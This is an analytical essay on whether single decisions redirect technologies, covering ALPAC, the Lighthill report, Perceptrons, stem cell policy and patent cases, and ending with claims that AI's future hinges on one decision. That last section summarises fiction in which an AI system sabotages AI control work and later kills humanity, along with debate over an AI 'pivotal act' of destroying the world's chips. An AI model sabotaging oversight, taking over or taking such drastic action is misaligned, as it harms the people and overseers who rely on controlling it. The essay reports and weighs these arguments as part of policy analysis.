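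The method needed a great many translated sentences in electronic form. IBM had about three million sentence pairs from Canadian parliamentary debates. At about 20 words a sentence, that is some 700 million characters, while a large computer of 1966 held roughly one million in main memory. Most text in 1966 existed only on paper, and someone had to type it onto punched cards before a computer could use it. *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how small memories and slow storage had already limited researchers in the 1950s.

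A larger American machine translation field might still have collected bilingual texts sooner. But the breakthrough came from speech recognition researchers, whose field ALPAC had not examined, and they could not begin until the data and computers they needed existed.

### Verdict on the ALPAC report

The committee was unanimous, and two of its members had already left machine translation in disappointment. The Air Force and the CIA had begun to withdraw on their own, so someone would probably have called for cuts at the NSF within a few years, though perhaps less harshly and without making the field an embarrassment.

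Countries that kept funding machine translation had useful systems earlier, mainly for weather forecasts and rough drafts, but in the 1980s their general translations still needed heavy correction. The Pentagon was funding translation research again by the early 1990s. The 1966 report probably delayed American research by ten to twenty years and left the lead to Canada, Europe and Japan, but it is unlikely to have delayed good machine translation by more than a few years.

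### Lighthill's survey of British AI

Lighthill wrote that machine translation had produced the "most notorious disappointments" in the whole field, and he cited the "careful review" by ALPAC, the American committee, in support. The two reports blamed for AI's early troubles were therefore not independent judgments.

James Lighthill held Isaac Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluids and aircraft noise. Brian Flowers, the chairman of the Science Research Council, which paid for most British university science, approached him in September 1971, deliberately choosing an outsider. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a critical response, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with artificial intelligence. Lighthill consulted about fifty people and charged the council £491.40 for 39 days'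 work.

The council had practical reasons for asking. Applications for AI grants were growing, and Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, the expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests the council was worried about the cost. The historian Jon Agar, working from Lighthill's papers, concludes in *What is science for* (2020) that the council gave early direction to a report that was supposed to be independent.

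*Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) presents the survey, dated July 1972, together with several replies. Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed letters, and Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. He thought both were worthwhile, though disappointing so far. Category B, which he called "Building Robots", was meant to connect them, and included general problem-solving programs and computer chess. He thought it was failing, and that without it AI was not really a single field.

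Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If every chess position allows 30 legal moves, a program that looks four moves ahead must consider 810,000 sequences, and one that looks six ahead, 729 million. Faster computers help little against such growth. He argued that programs did well only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of one subject. He admired DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory data. He also praised Terry Winograd's program, which held conversations in English about toy blocks on an imaginary table, but doubted that its methods would work in a larger world.

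The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that category B was basic research into how intelligence works, with aims of its own, and that the other two categories would run short of ideas and trained people without it. Michie objected too. But the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham largely agreed with Lighthill, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, disputed little except the emphasis on the brain's physical structure. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a very similar picture of the field some years earlier, with two solid areas and a question mark on the bridge between them.

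### Why British funding fell and then returned

Lighthill made no recommendations about funding, and the published version of his report left out his comments on particular British projects. Support for the field still dwindled, and an introduction to the report's online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade. Accounts of the decline seldom give grant totals, so its size is uncertain.

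Martin Lam, a former civil servant, explains in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) how Lighthill's survey could do more harm than its text seems to justify. He had served on a government research board and a jury in the same period, and noticed that members of both were reluctant to speak until someone stated a strong opinion, which the others then adopted. Lam thinks most of the people Lighthill influenced had never read him and knew only that he was against AI. He also thinks that without the survey, officials would have gone on making inconsistent decisions, some of them favourable to AI.

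The field was already weak, however. Sutherland, who was defending it, wrote that much British basic research was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He thought Britain had too few good researchers to justify spending a large sum such as £1 million at once. Personal quarrels also divided Edinburgh, the biggest centre. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his survey had helped the university by letting it sideline Michie, though he was defending his own record.

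American AI research lost funding at about the same time for other reasons. In 1969 Congress passed an amendment, sponsored by Senator Mike Mansfield, that limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military purpose. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had funded the main AI laboratories generously and with few conditions, began asking for practical results. It spent about $15 million on speech understanding between 1971 and 1976, then declined to fund a successor. American researchers were worried enough about Lighthill's survey to write to Flowers in protest in 1973, but Congress had acted three years before Lighthill finished it. The next AI winter came without a famous report, after the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 and many commercial programs performed disappointingly.

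Rivalry with Japan led Britain to change its mind about AI after a decade of doubt, much as Dafoe would expect. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a plan to build computers that could reason. In October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill ten years earlier, helped to write a review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The Alvey programme began in 1983 with £350 million for computing research over five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. It covered AI, among other subjects, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". According to Lam, the official reviewer of that part estimated that it had added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI.

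### Verdict on Lighthill's report

Flowers's choice of Lighthill as author could more easily have gone another way than anything in ALPAC's case. Agar shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, and Sutherland or Michie would have written a very different report. The council was already worried about the cost and might still have said no. It might also have bought one American computer and continued with modest grants.

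The United States had no equivalent of the Lighthill report, but its AI researchers suffered cuts too. Their laboratories were larger and had other sponsors, so they came through the 1970s in better condition. Some British researchers moved there, including Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and went to California after having difficulty finding funding in Britain. British interest in AI returned once the country saw a foreign competitor.

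Lighthill's survey probably made the decline of AI research in Britain deeper and longer, and caused some researchers to relocate. It did not end AI research there or change the course of AI. Lighthill also reported that researchers generally believed nobody would build broad systems that learn for themselves in the twentieth century, and they were roughly correct.

### How *Perceptrons* got the blame

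In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort patterns from examples. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed such machines in *Perceptrons* (1969). According to many accounts, the book stopped neural network research until the 1980s.

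A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold *t*. It learns by adjusting the weights whenever its output is wrong. Suppose it should output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both off, the total is 0, so *t* must be at least 0. With only one on, the total is that input's weight, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. But with both inputs on, the output should be "no", which requires a sum no greater than *t*, so no choice of weights works.

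Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind. A second layer of units removes the difficulty in the example, but nobody then had a good way to train such a network. Minsky and Papert guessed that work on more layers would be sterile.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He found that neural network researchers had known for years of the limits described in *Perceptrons*, and that several of the main groups had moved on before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing, and Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to a robot that planned its actions with logical rules. Others, such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Stephen Grossberg in the United States, kept working on neural networks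 after 1969.

Olazaran argues that the proofs alone did not settle the matter. While rule-based AI was becoming established and taking most of the money, people took the proofs to mean that neural networks cannot work, and the book then justified a choice that funders and researchers had largely made. In 1986, Hinton and others popularised a way to train networks with several layers, and they used the same story to explain why a good idea had been neglected for so long. Papert later mocked this version as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White.

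Stories about the two government reports formed in a similar way. Researchers find it easier to blame a committee or a hostile outsider than to admit that their programs did not work, and their opponents can cite an official verdict. Agar notes that professional historians have written surprisingly few general histories of AI, which leaves much of the story to participants and journalists.

Even an honest summary can exaggerate a report's impact, and readers are more likely to remember it than a longer account. Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that ALPAC "virtually ended" American machine translation research for more than a decade. His longer article lists the projects that had closed before the report and those that survived it, and warns against exaggerating its impact.

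*Perceptrons* was a book by two researchers, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, so it involved no vote. Others already knew its main point, and Minsky and Papert said in 1988 that progress had nearly stopped before they published. Researchers in Finland and Japan who kept working on neural networks did not produce powerful ones in the 1970s, when computers were slow and data scarce. The neglect ended within twenty years. The book probably discouraged some students and funders and may have delayed the work by a few years, but it did not cause the abandonment people blame on it.

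## Decisions measured against comparison groups, and lists of abandoned technologies

People remember Asilomar, the Betamax ruling and Lighthill's report because somebody credited or blamed them for a large effect. Judging every famous case correctly would still not show how often institutional decisions redirect technologies, because nobody knows how many forgotten decisions there were for each famous one. Two other kinds of evidence help a little. Economists have used comparison groups to measure the effects of particular decisions, as Dugoua did for CFC substitutes and Lerner for cloud computing. Other researchers have listed technologies that somebody could have pursued but didn't.

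### American stem cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, which meant destroying the embryos. Congress had barred federal money for such research in 1995, so Thomson used money from a biotechnology company, Geron. In August 2000, under Bill Clinton, the NIH offered to pay for work on cells that others had already extracted. George W. Bush then won the presidency by 537 votes in Florida, and his administration put the grant applications on hold.

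In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that let scientists use federal money to study existing lines of stem cells (colonies that descend from one embryo and keep dividing) but not to create or study new ones. He did not restrict private or state money. Few of the approved lines were useful for treating patients, because mouse cells from the cultures had contaminated most of them. Scientists who wanted to study newer lines had to find other money and, if they also had a federal grant, do that work in a separate laboratory.

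To measure how much this harmed American science, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, started from 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, listed in an NIH report two months before Bush's decision. They counted the later papers that cited these each year and noted whether the lead laboratory was American. Other countries were catching up in many sciences, so the American share might have fallen anyway. They therefore did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Americans had pioneered both subjects in 1998, and biologists thought both very promising. Hardly any laboratory worked on both, so scientists were unlikely to have moved from one to the other because of the rule.

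To illustrate the comparison, suppose American laboratories at first write half of the citing papers in each subject, and later write 40 percent in RNA interference but only 30 percent in stem cells. They would then be writing 0.67 papers for each foreign one in RNA interference and 0.43 in stem cells. The second ratio is about 36 percent lower than the first, so American stem cell research would be about 36 percent below the level expected from RNA interference.

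The actual shortfall was about that size, averaging 35 to 40 percent, but it varied over time. American output was 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003. The gap averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Scientists with money or foreign colleagues recovered best. Laboratories at the 25 leading American universities were almost back to the expected level after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the expected level only in 2001. Several states also promised money, but none paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

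The August announcement can't explain most of the 2001 drop, because scientific papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the election, which is plausible but means that they measured the effect of the whole political episode, not just the rule. The result also depends on the comparison group. When they compared human embryonic cells with other stem cell research, on animals or on adult tissue, the American shortfall showed up clearly only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to mouse ones, so the policy would also affect the comparison group.

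President Bush's stem cell funding rule could plausibly have gone differently, since Al Gore had proposed a very different policy and nearly won. The rule delayed some American work by a few years and moved some of it abroad, but it did not redirect the technology. The study found no significant change in how much research the stem cell papers inspired worldwide, compared with papers on RNA interference. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

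### Bell's patents and the transistor

In January 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, for monopolising telephone equipment. The government wanted to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The Defense Department relied on AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, and lobbied to keep the company whole. The two sides settled on 24 January 1956. Bell kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also agreed to let others use its existing patents without paying, except for three large firms that already had their own arrangements with Bell. The settlement opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force.

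Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, concluded that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The figures here come from their 2017 working paper of the same title. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit to 70,180 patents of other owners with the same publication year, technical class and number of citations by 1949.

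Until 1954, inventors cited Bell's patents and the comparison patents at the same rate. From 1955, a year after Bell offered to license its patents as part of a deal, other companies cited Bell's patents more. Over the next five years, citations rose 17 percent, or by about 1,000. Individual inventors and young, small companies cited Bell's patents 32 percent more, and everyone else about 6 percent more.

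Hardly any of the extra work concerned telephone equipment, the industry the government had meant to open up. About 42 percent of Bell's patents were in that industry, but the industry's main customers were Bell's own telephone companies, which bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. A free patent was therefore of little use to a rival.

The best-known claim about the case's influence concerns the transistor, the small electronic switch used in modern computers, for which three Bell physicists shared the 1956 Nobel Prize. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the antitrust suit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started". If he meant the 1956 settlement, the dates don't support the claim, because Bell had been licensing the transistor for nearly four years by then. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies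 attended Bell's nine-day course on the technology, which included a factory tour. Thirty companies then paid $25,000 each for a licence, as an advance on royalties. Bell cut its royalty rate from 5 percent of a transistor's selling price in 1950 to 2 percent in 1953.

The citations fit these dates, since other companies' citations of Bell's transistor patents rose from 1953 and did not jump again in 1956, when the royalties ended. Moore could still be right about the suit itself, which the government had filed three years before the course. Watzinger and colleagues say Bell's managers licensed the device on easy terms to avoid drawing attention to the company's market power, but acknowledge that the records do not settle the question. Jack Morton, who led the work of producing transistors in quantity, wanted to share the technology so that Bell could learn from other people's improvements,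 and he might have prevailed without any lawsuit.

The size of the transistor's effect is also uncertain. Inventors cited the transistor patents 52 percent more than the matched patents, about four times the gain for Bell's other patents. But no matched patent was really comparable to the transistor, and other inventors would surely have built on it heavily in any case.

The lawsuit and the settlement changed who could use the transistor and may have brought its spread forward by a few years. They could not have caused its invention, because Bell's physicists had already built the first one.

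### Patents struck down by randomly chosen judges

Presidents and prosecutors make decisions for reasons that may also affect the outcome. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, comes close to removing this problem because a computer program picks the judges at random. Three judges hear each case, and the majority decides.

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, collected 1,357 of the court's rulings on patent validity from 1983 to 2008. The court struck down at least part of the patent in 39 percent of them. Simply comparing these patents with those it upheld would be misleading, because owners spend more to defend patents on promising technologies, which others are also keen to build on.

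The judges differed enormously, however. One voted against patents in 24 percent of cases and another in 76 percent. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the shares of votes that three judges cast against patents in their other cases, the chance that at least two of them vote against the next one is

*f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ + *f*₁*f*₂(1 − *f*₃) + *f*₁(1 − *f*₂)*f*₃ + (1 − *f*₁)*f*₂*f*₃

Galasso and Schankerman estimated the effect of a ruling using only differences in how likely panels of judges are to strike down a patent. Which panel a patent owner gets is a matter of chance and has nothing to do with the technology. Three judges who each vote against patents 30 percent of the time would strike down about 22 percent of them, while three who do so 60 percent of the time would strike down about 65 percent.

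On average, striking down a patent raised the number of citations it received from other patent owners by about 50 percent over the following five years. The rise began about two years after the ruling, which is more consistent with new research than with publicity. For most patents, however, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. It appeared in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or machinery.

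Nearly all of the average increase in citations after a patent was lost came from small firms building on large firms' patents. Small firms' citations to these patents rose by about 520 percent when the large firm lost its patent. Large firms owned about a fifth of the patents, and small firms made up about half of those citing them, so this group contributed about 52 percentage points (520 × 0.2 × 0.5), enough to account for the whole average.

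Citations measure innovation only indirectly, so Galasso and Schankerman used more direct measures in two fields. Applications to sell new medical devices also rose after the court struck down a related patent. In drugs, they counted clinical trials and again found no clear change.

In their model of licensing, the same ruling can either help or hinder later work. Suppose an improvement to a patented invention costs 6 to develop and will be worth either 10 or 8. The developer knows which, but the patent owner does not. The developer will accept a licence fee of 2 in both cases and a fee of 4 only if the improvement is worth 10. If the owner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is worth 10, a fee of 4 brings in 2.4 on average, so the owner asks for 4. As a result, 40 percent of the time nobody develops the improvement.

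Without the patent, two rival developers would each hesitate, since the loser of the race gets nothing. In the model, at least one of them still goes ahead about 88 percent of the time, so cancelling the patent helps. But if the owner thinks the chance of a high value is only 40 percent, charging the lower fee earns more. A developer then always accepts it, while without the patent the improvement would appear only about 83 percent of the time.

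Only about one American patent in 2,000 reaches this court on a question of validity. Those that do are unusually valuable, so the effect on an ordinary patent is probably smaller. Cancelling a patent after the inventor has done the work also differs from never offering one, because without the chance of a patent the inventor might not have started.

Even so, this study comes closer than the others to the question of frequency, because Galasso and Schankerman gathered one court's rulings over a quarter of a century instead of choosing a famous one. Each ruling was close, since another panel might well have decided differently. A minority of the rulings had large effects on later work, and most had no detectable effect.

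### What citation counts leave out

A citation count has to start from an existing invention. Furman and colleagues could measure how much work followed Thomson's discovery, and in which countries, but not whether someone else would have isolated the cells if he had failed. They also warn that their method is very poor at detecting a policy that drives scientists into an entirely new field, since those scientists may stop citing the old papers. The method could therefore miss a decision that redirected a technology in this way.

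The effects that economists measure in this way are moderate. Watzinger and colleagues review earlier studies of what happens when patent rights are removed or weakened, and report effects ranging from none for patents on genes, through 10 to 20 percent in biotechnology and chemistry, to the 50 percent that Galasso and Schankerman found. In a field where the amount of research doubles every five years, a 17 percent increase brings research to the level it would have reached about a year later anyway, and a 50 percent increase brings it to the level it would have reached about three years later. By this rough measure, effects of this size amount to changes in timing.

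Early differences could grow if returns increase with adoption, as in Arthur's model, and there is a hint of this in the Bell study. In technical categories with at least one opened Bell patent, other companies applied for more patents than in similar categories without one, and the gap kept widening after 1960, when most of the opened patents had expired. But the gap had begun to widen in 1953, before the settlement, and Bell had probably done its research where technology was moving fastest.

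Economists also need a decision with a clear date and a similar group that it did not affect. A treaty that binds every country, or a standard that a whole industry adopts, leaves no such group. The decisions most capable of redirecting a technology are therefore among the hardest to study this way, and the sample behind the moderate results tends to leave them out.

### A list of technologies that people held back from

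Lists of abandoned technologies start instead with technologies that do not exist or that few people use. Matthijs Maas, who writes on law and AI governance, discusses about twenty examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), drawn from a larger collection then in progress. He looked for cases in which people delayed or gave up a promising technology, often one that contemporaries thought inevitable. He argues that such restraint has been more common than most people think.

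Several of his examples have no decision behind them. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. He attributes the decline of the early electric car, which had once sold as well as petrol cars in the United States, to drivers' tastes. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and this delay seems to have been longer than those caused by most real laws.

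Perhaps six of the twenty cases do trace to one body, but others generally made the same choice or work went ahead elsewhere. President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft in March 1961, after about 15 years and $1 billion. Engineers had not found a way to shield the crew without making the aircraft too heavy, and long-range missiles were taking over its job. The Soviet Union soon gave up its version too. France cancelled a hovertrain line in July 1974, a month after signing the contract. Maas blames conflicts of interest within the French elite, but Britain had already dropped its hovertrain in 1973. A Soviet committee's refusal to build OGAS, a planned national computer network, affected only the Soviet Union, since American researchers were already linking their computers.

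Among decisions to abandon a technology, the Tokugawa shoguns' restriction of guns in Japan has the best claim to have changed the technology's course. Maas credits the shoguns with a firearms ban that lasted 250 years, although it was closer to a restriction than a ban. Japan had few foreign contacts and no serious military rival, conditions under which Dafoe would expect restraint to be possible. Guns kept improving everywhere else, and Japan quickly adopted the new ones once foreign warships arrived in the 1850s.

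Maas also counts nuclear weapons programmes. Between 31 and 38 states started or considered one, and most of them stopped. Many did so through a single government decision, and some of these decisions may have prevented wars. Like Austria's referendum, they did not end the technology itself, because other countries kept their weapons.

A list of abandoned technologies can also give the wrong cause for an abandonment. Maas writes that treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. The best-known programme, American cloud seeding to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes, stopped in July 1972, but governments did not sign the treaty against such methods until 1977. Senators and journalists had exposed the programme by then, and the treaty is better evidence that few people wanted to resume it than that treaties ended it.

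### Three cases studied in more depth

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the research group AI Impacts, studied three cases in which people held back from using a technology even though somebody seemed to have a strong reason to use it. The table gives the value at stake and the main dates from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value at stake | Dates | Main explanation |
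|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Proposed in 1974; scientific taboo broken in 2006 | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | 1964, 1987 and 2011: a cancelled Californian plant, Italy's referendum, Germany's decision to close its reactors | Political decisions, local opposition that became national, and accidents |
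| Human challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the covid pandemic | 1974: a US law that set up ethics boards | Boards bear the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for instance by spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

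None of the three resulted from a single decision. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes them mostly to social norms, especially those backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would lose its standing with doctors as well as pay fines. Such norms build up through many decisions by people acting without coordination. For challenge trials, the 1974 American law on ethics boards came closest to being a turning point, but it followed a public scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Doctors' organisations around the world had already adopted ethical rules for human experiments in 1964. The trials also continued after the law, and researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, on 25 kinds of infection.

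Climate scientists had avoided geoengineering for decades when, in 2006, the editor of a major journal decided to publish an essay on it by the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold, one of the steepest changes after a single identifiable act in this literature. But the increase was only in papers, many of them computer simulations. Activists and scientists still blocked field experiments, and no country has deployed the technology on a large scale. Crutzen wrote out of frustration at slow progress on emissions, which many of his colleagues shared, so someone else of his standing might well have broken the taboo within a few years.

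Nuclear power offers more decisions to choose from, and many of them depend on one another. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's government decided to close all its reactors by 2022. An earlier government had passed a phase-out in 2002 with roughly the same end date, and Chancellor Merkel's government had postponed it only in 2010. The 2011 decision returned Germany to roughly the plan it had left less than a year earlier. It may still have mattered, since the postponement would have kept reactors running for about twelve more years on average.

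Nuclear power also shows that limiting a technology's use can slow its improvement, much as Cowan's argument about learning would suggest. According to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition reduced orders from about 1970, giving engineers fewer chances to learn, and American safety oversight has raised construction costs tenfold. In this account, each lost order made the next one less likely, and no single decision mattered greatly.

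### Whether the abandoned technologies would have worked

One objection to the lists is that people gave up many of these technologies because they did not work well or were not worth the cost. Maas accepts that this was the reason in some cases, or at least what the people involved believed, but argues that readers assume it too quickly. He says that when a state forgoes a weapon out of caution, later observers tend to conclude that the weapon was never practical.

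He is right that hindsight can mislead, but the objection still removes a good part of the list. It applies to the nuclear-powered aircraft and the hovertrain, and probably to the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima and more powerful than any military commander's target required.

AI Impacts has a related doubt about whether its own cases show strong restraint. A technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world but much less to anyone who could decide to build it. For example, a faster trial in 2020 might have saved many lives, but Pfizer or Moderna would not necessarily have sold more vaccine, since demand was not changing that quickly. The group could not tell whether people had resisted an incentive closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and it considers this the biggest reason for doubt.

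Most of the listed technologies that people abandoned worldwide were of doubtful value, while those that clearly worked, such as nuclear power, usually declined only in some countries. CFCs, which AI Impacts lists without having investigated them, are an exception, but ending their use took a series of decisions.

### Selection bias in both directions

Selection bias distorts the famous cases and the lists in opposite ways. Maas stresses the gaps in the record. Histories cover weapons that were built and used, but they say little or nothing about those that a committee quietly rejected, and some rejected ideas left no documents at all. If such cases are common, people underestimate how many decisions have stopped a technology.

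Decisions that changed nothing are also missing. Legislatures vote on research budgets every year, agencies approve and refuse thousands of products, and companies drop projects every week. In most cases a competitor does the same thing a little later, or the project would have failed anyway, and nobody writes a history of it. Some become famous because something important happened soon afterwards and people connected the two. Since nobody counts the rest, people overestimate how likely any given decision is to matter.

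A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose institutions make 1,000 large decisions about technology, and 20 of them redirect one. People remember 10 of those 20. They also remember about 20 of the other 980 and wrongly believe they did the same.

| | Remembered | Forgotten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected a technology | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Did not | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
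| Total | about 30 | about 970 | 1,000 |

A historian who investigated all 30 famous decisions, and judged each one correctly, would find that about a third had redirected a technology. The true rate for decisions in general is 2 percent, so generalizing from the famous cases would overstate it by a factor of about 17. The historian would also miss half of the real redirections, because nobody remembers them.

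These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people are 25 times as likely to remember a decision that redirected a technology as one that did not. If they were only 5 times as likely, and the historian still found that a third of the famous cases were real, the true rate would be about 9 percent. If they were equally likely to remember either kind, it would be a third. The same record of famous cases is therefore compatible with rates from 2 percent or lower up to about 33 percent, and studying more famous cases cannot narrow the range.

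It would help to start from a complete record instead. A researcher could list every vote that one legislature took on a technology in a given decade, draw some at random, and apply the same tests to each. Galasso and Schankerman did something similar for patents, where a court keeps a full record and a computer assigns the judges at random. Parliaments and ministries also keep records, but they don't assign members to decisions at random, so the researcher would still have to judge each counterfactual individually.

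## Claims that AI's future turns on a single decision

Unlike historians, who can look up what happened after a decision, people who argue about AI often have to judge one before anyone has made it. Many of them make a pivotal-moment claim, which holds that one decision, or a short series of decisions, will settle a technology's long-run future.

### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known claim of this kind appears in *AI 2027*, a story that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast episode on its sequel.

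By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 and makes a year of progress in algorithms every week. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work meant to keep AI under control. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind.

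The story AI 2027 has two endings, which depend on a committee's vote on whether to slow down AI development. In one, the committee votes six to four to continue, and a few years later AI systems kill everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it votes eight to two to slow down. The United States then merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a design whose reasoning people can read. They build a superintelligence, a system much better than any human at every mental task, and it obeys a small group of executives and officials.

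The vote's margins are fictional, so they are not evidence of how close a real committee's vote would be. The vote matters so much because OpenBrain has no close American competitor and DeepCent has only a tenth of the world's computing power. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same team at the AI Futures Project, puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If one company stopped in that scenario, two others would face the same choice about four weeks later.

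Other events in *AI 2027* have as good a claim to be decisive as the committee's vote. Without the leak there would be no committee, and after the vote to slow down, researchers still have to make breakthroughs in AI safety. *AI 2027* favors slowing down over racing but states that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. A follow-up scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, made a recommendation in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over about a decade. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, and governments keep the arrangement reversible until then. Governments would have to keep choosing such a plan for more than ten years, which makes it more like the series of ozone agreements than one committee's vote.

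### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for a more extreme version in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He assumed that an AI much more capable than humans would kill everyone by default, and that soon after one company could build such an AI, others could too, so a careful company that held back would gain only a little time. He concluded that the first developers would have to use their AI for a "pivotal act" strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His illustration was an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He meant it to show how powerful the act would need to be, and he didn't think anyone knew how to build an AI that could do it safely.

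Yudkowsky's argument about holding back applies the test of whether others would soon have made the same decision. Restraint by a single company fails that test if he is right about how quickly rivals follow. The rest of his argument is harder to accept because it requires a developer with enough of a lead to act and an AI that is both very powerful and obedient.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that a company planning such an act would alarm its rivals and make them race harder. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research on language models at OpenAI, replied the same year that no particular act needs to be pivotal. He argued that well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as helping with safety research or demonstrating the risks convincingly.

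Yudkowsky and Christiano both now want AI development to stop. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he called for a pause until safety and security are much better. It also covers many sceptics. A pause would still be one turning point, but many companies and governments would have to act together.

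### Whether this is an unusually influential time

Philosophers have asked more broadly whether people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than people at other times. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history". William MacAskill doubted this in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He asked when spending resources directly would do the most good, because someone who doubts that the best time is now could save them for later people to use.

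MacAskill's main argument concerns how much evidence is needed to show that ours is the most influential century. Suppose humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, and each century is equally likely to be the most influential. The chance that it is ours starts at 1 in 10,000. If the rapid progress of AI is a thousand times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in another, the chance rises only to about 9 percent. He added that people keep learning what matters and how to affect it, so later generations may use their influence better.

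Toby Ord, also at Oxford, replied that early centuries deserve more weight because humanity can destroy itself only once. If each century has a 1 percent chance of settling the future, the starting probability for ours is about 1 percent, and the same evidence raises it to about 91 percent. The two answers differ almost entirely because they start from different probabilities, and facts about AI can't determine which starting probability is right.

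MacAskill has since taken the possibility of a sudden change more seriously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and force people to make many high-stakes decisions quickly. Even if they are right, any one of those decisions might matter little.

### The proposal for agreed limits

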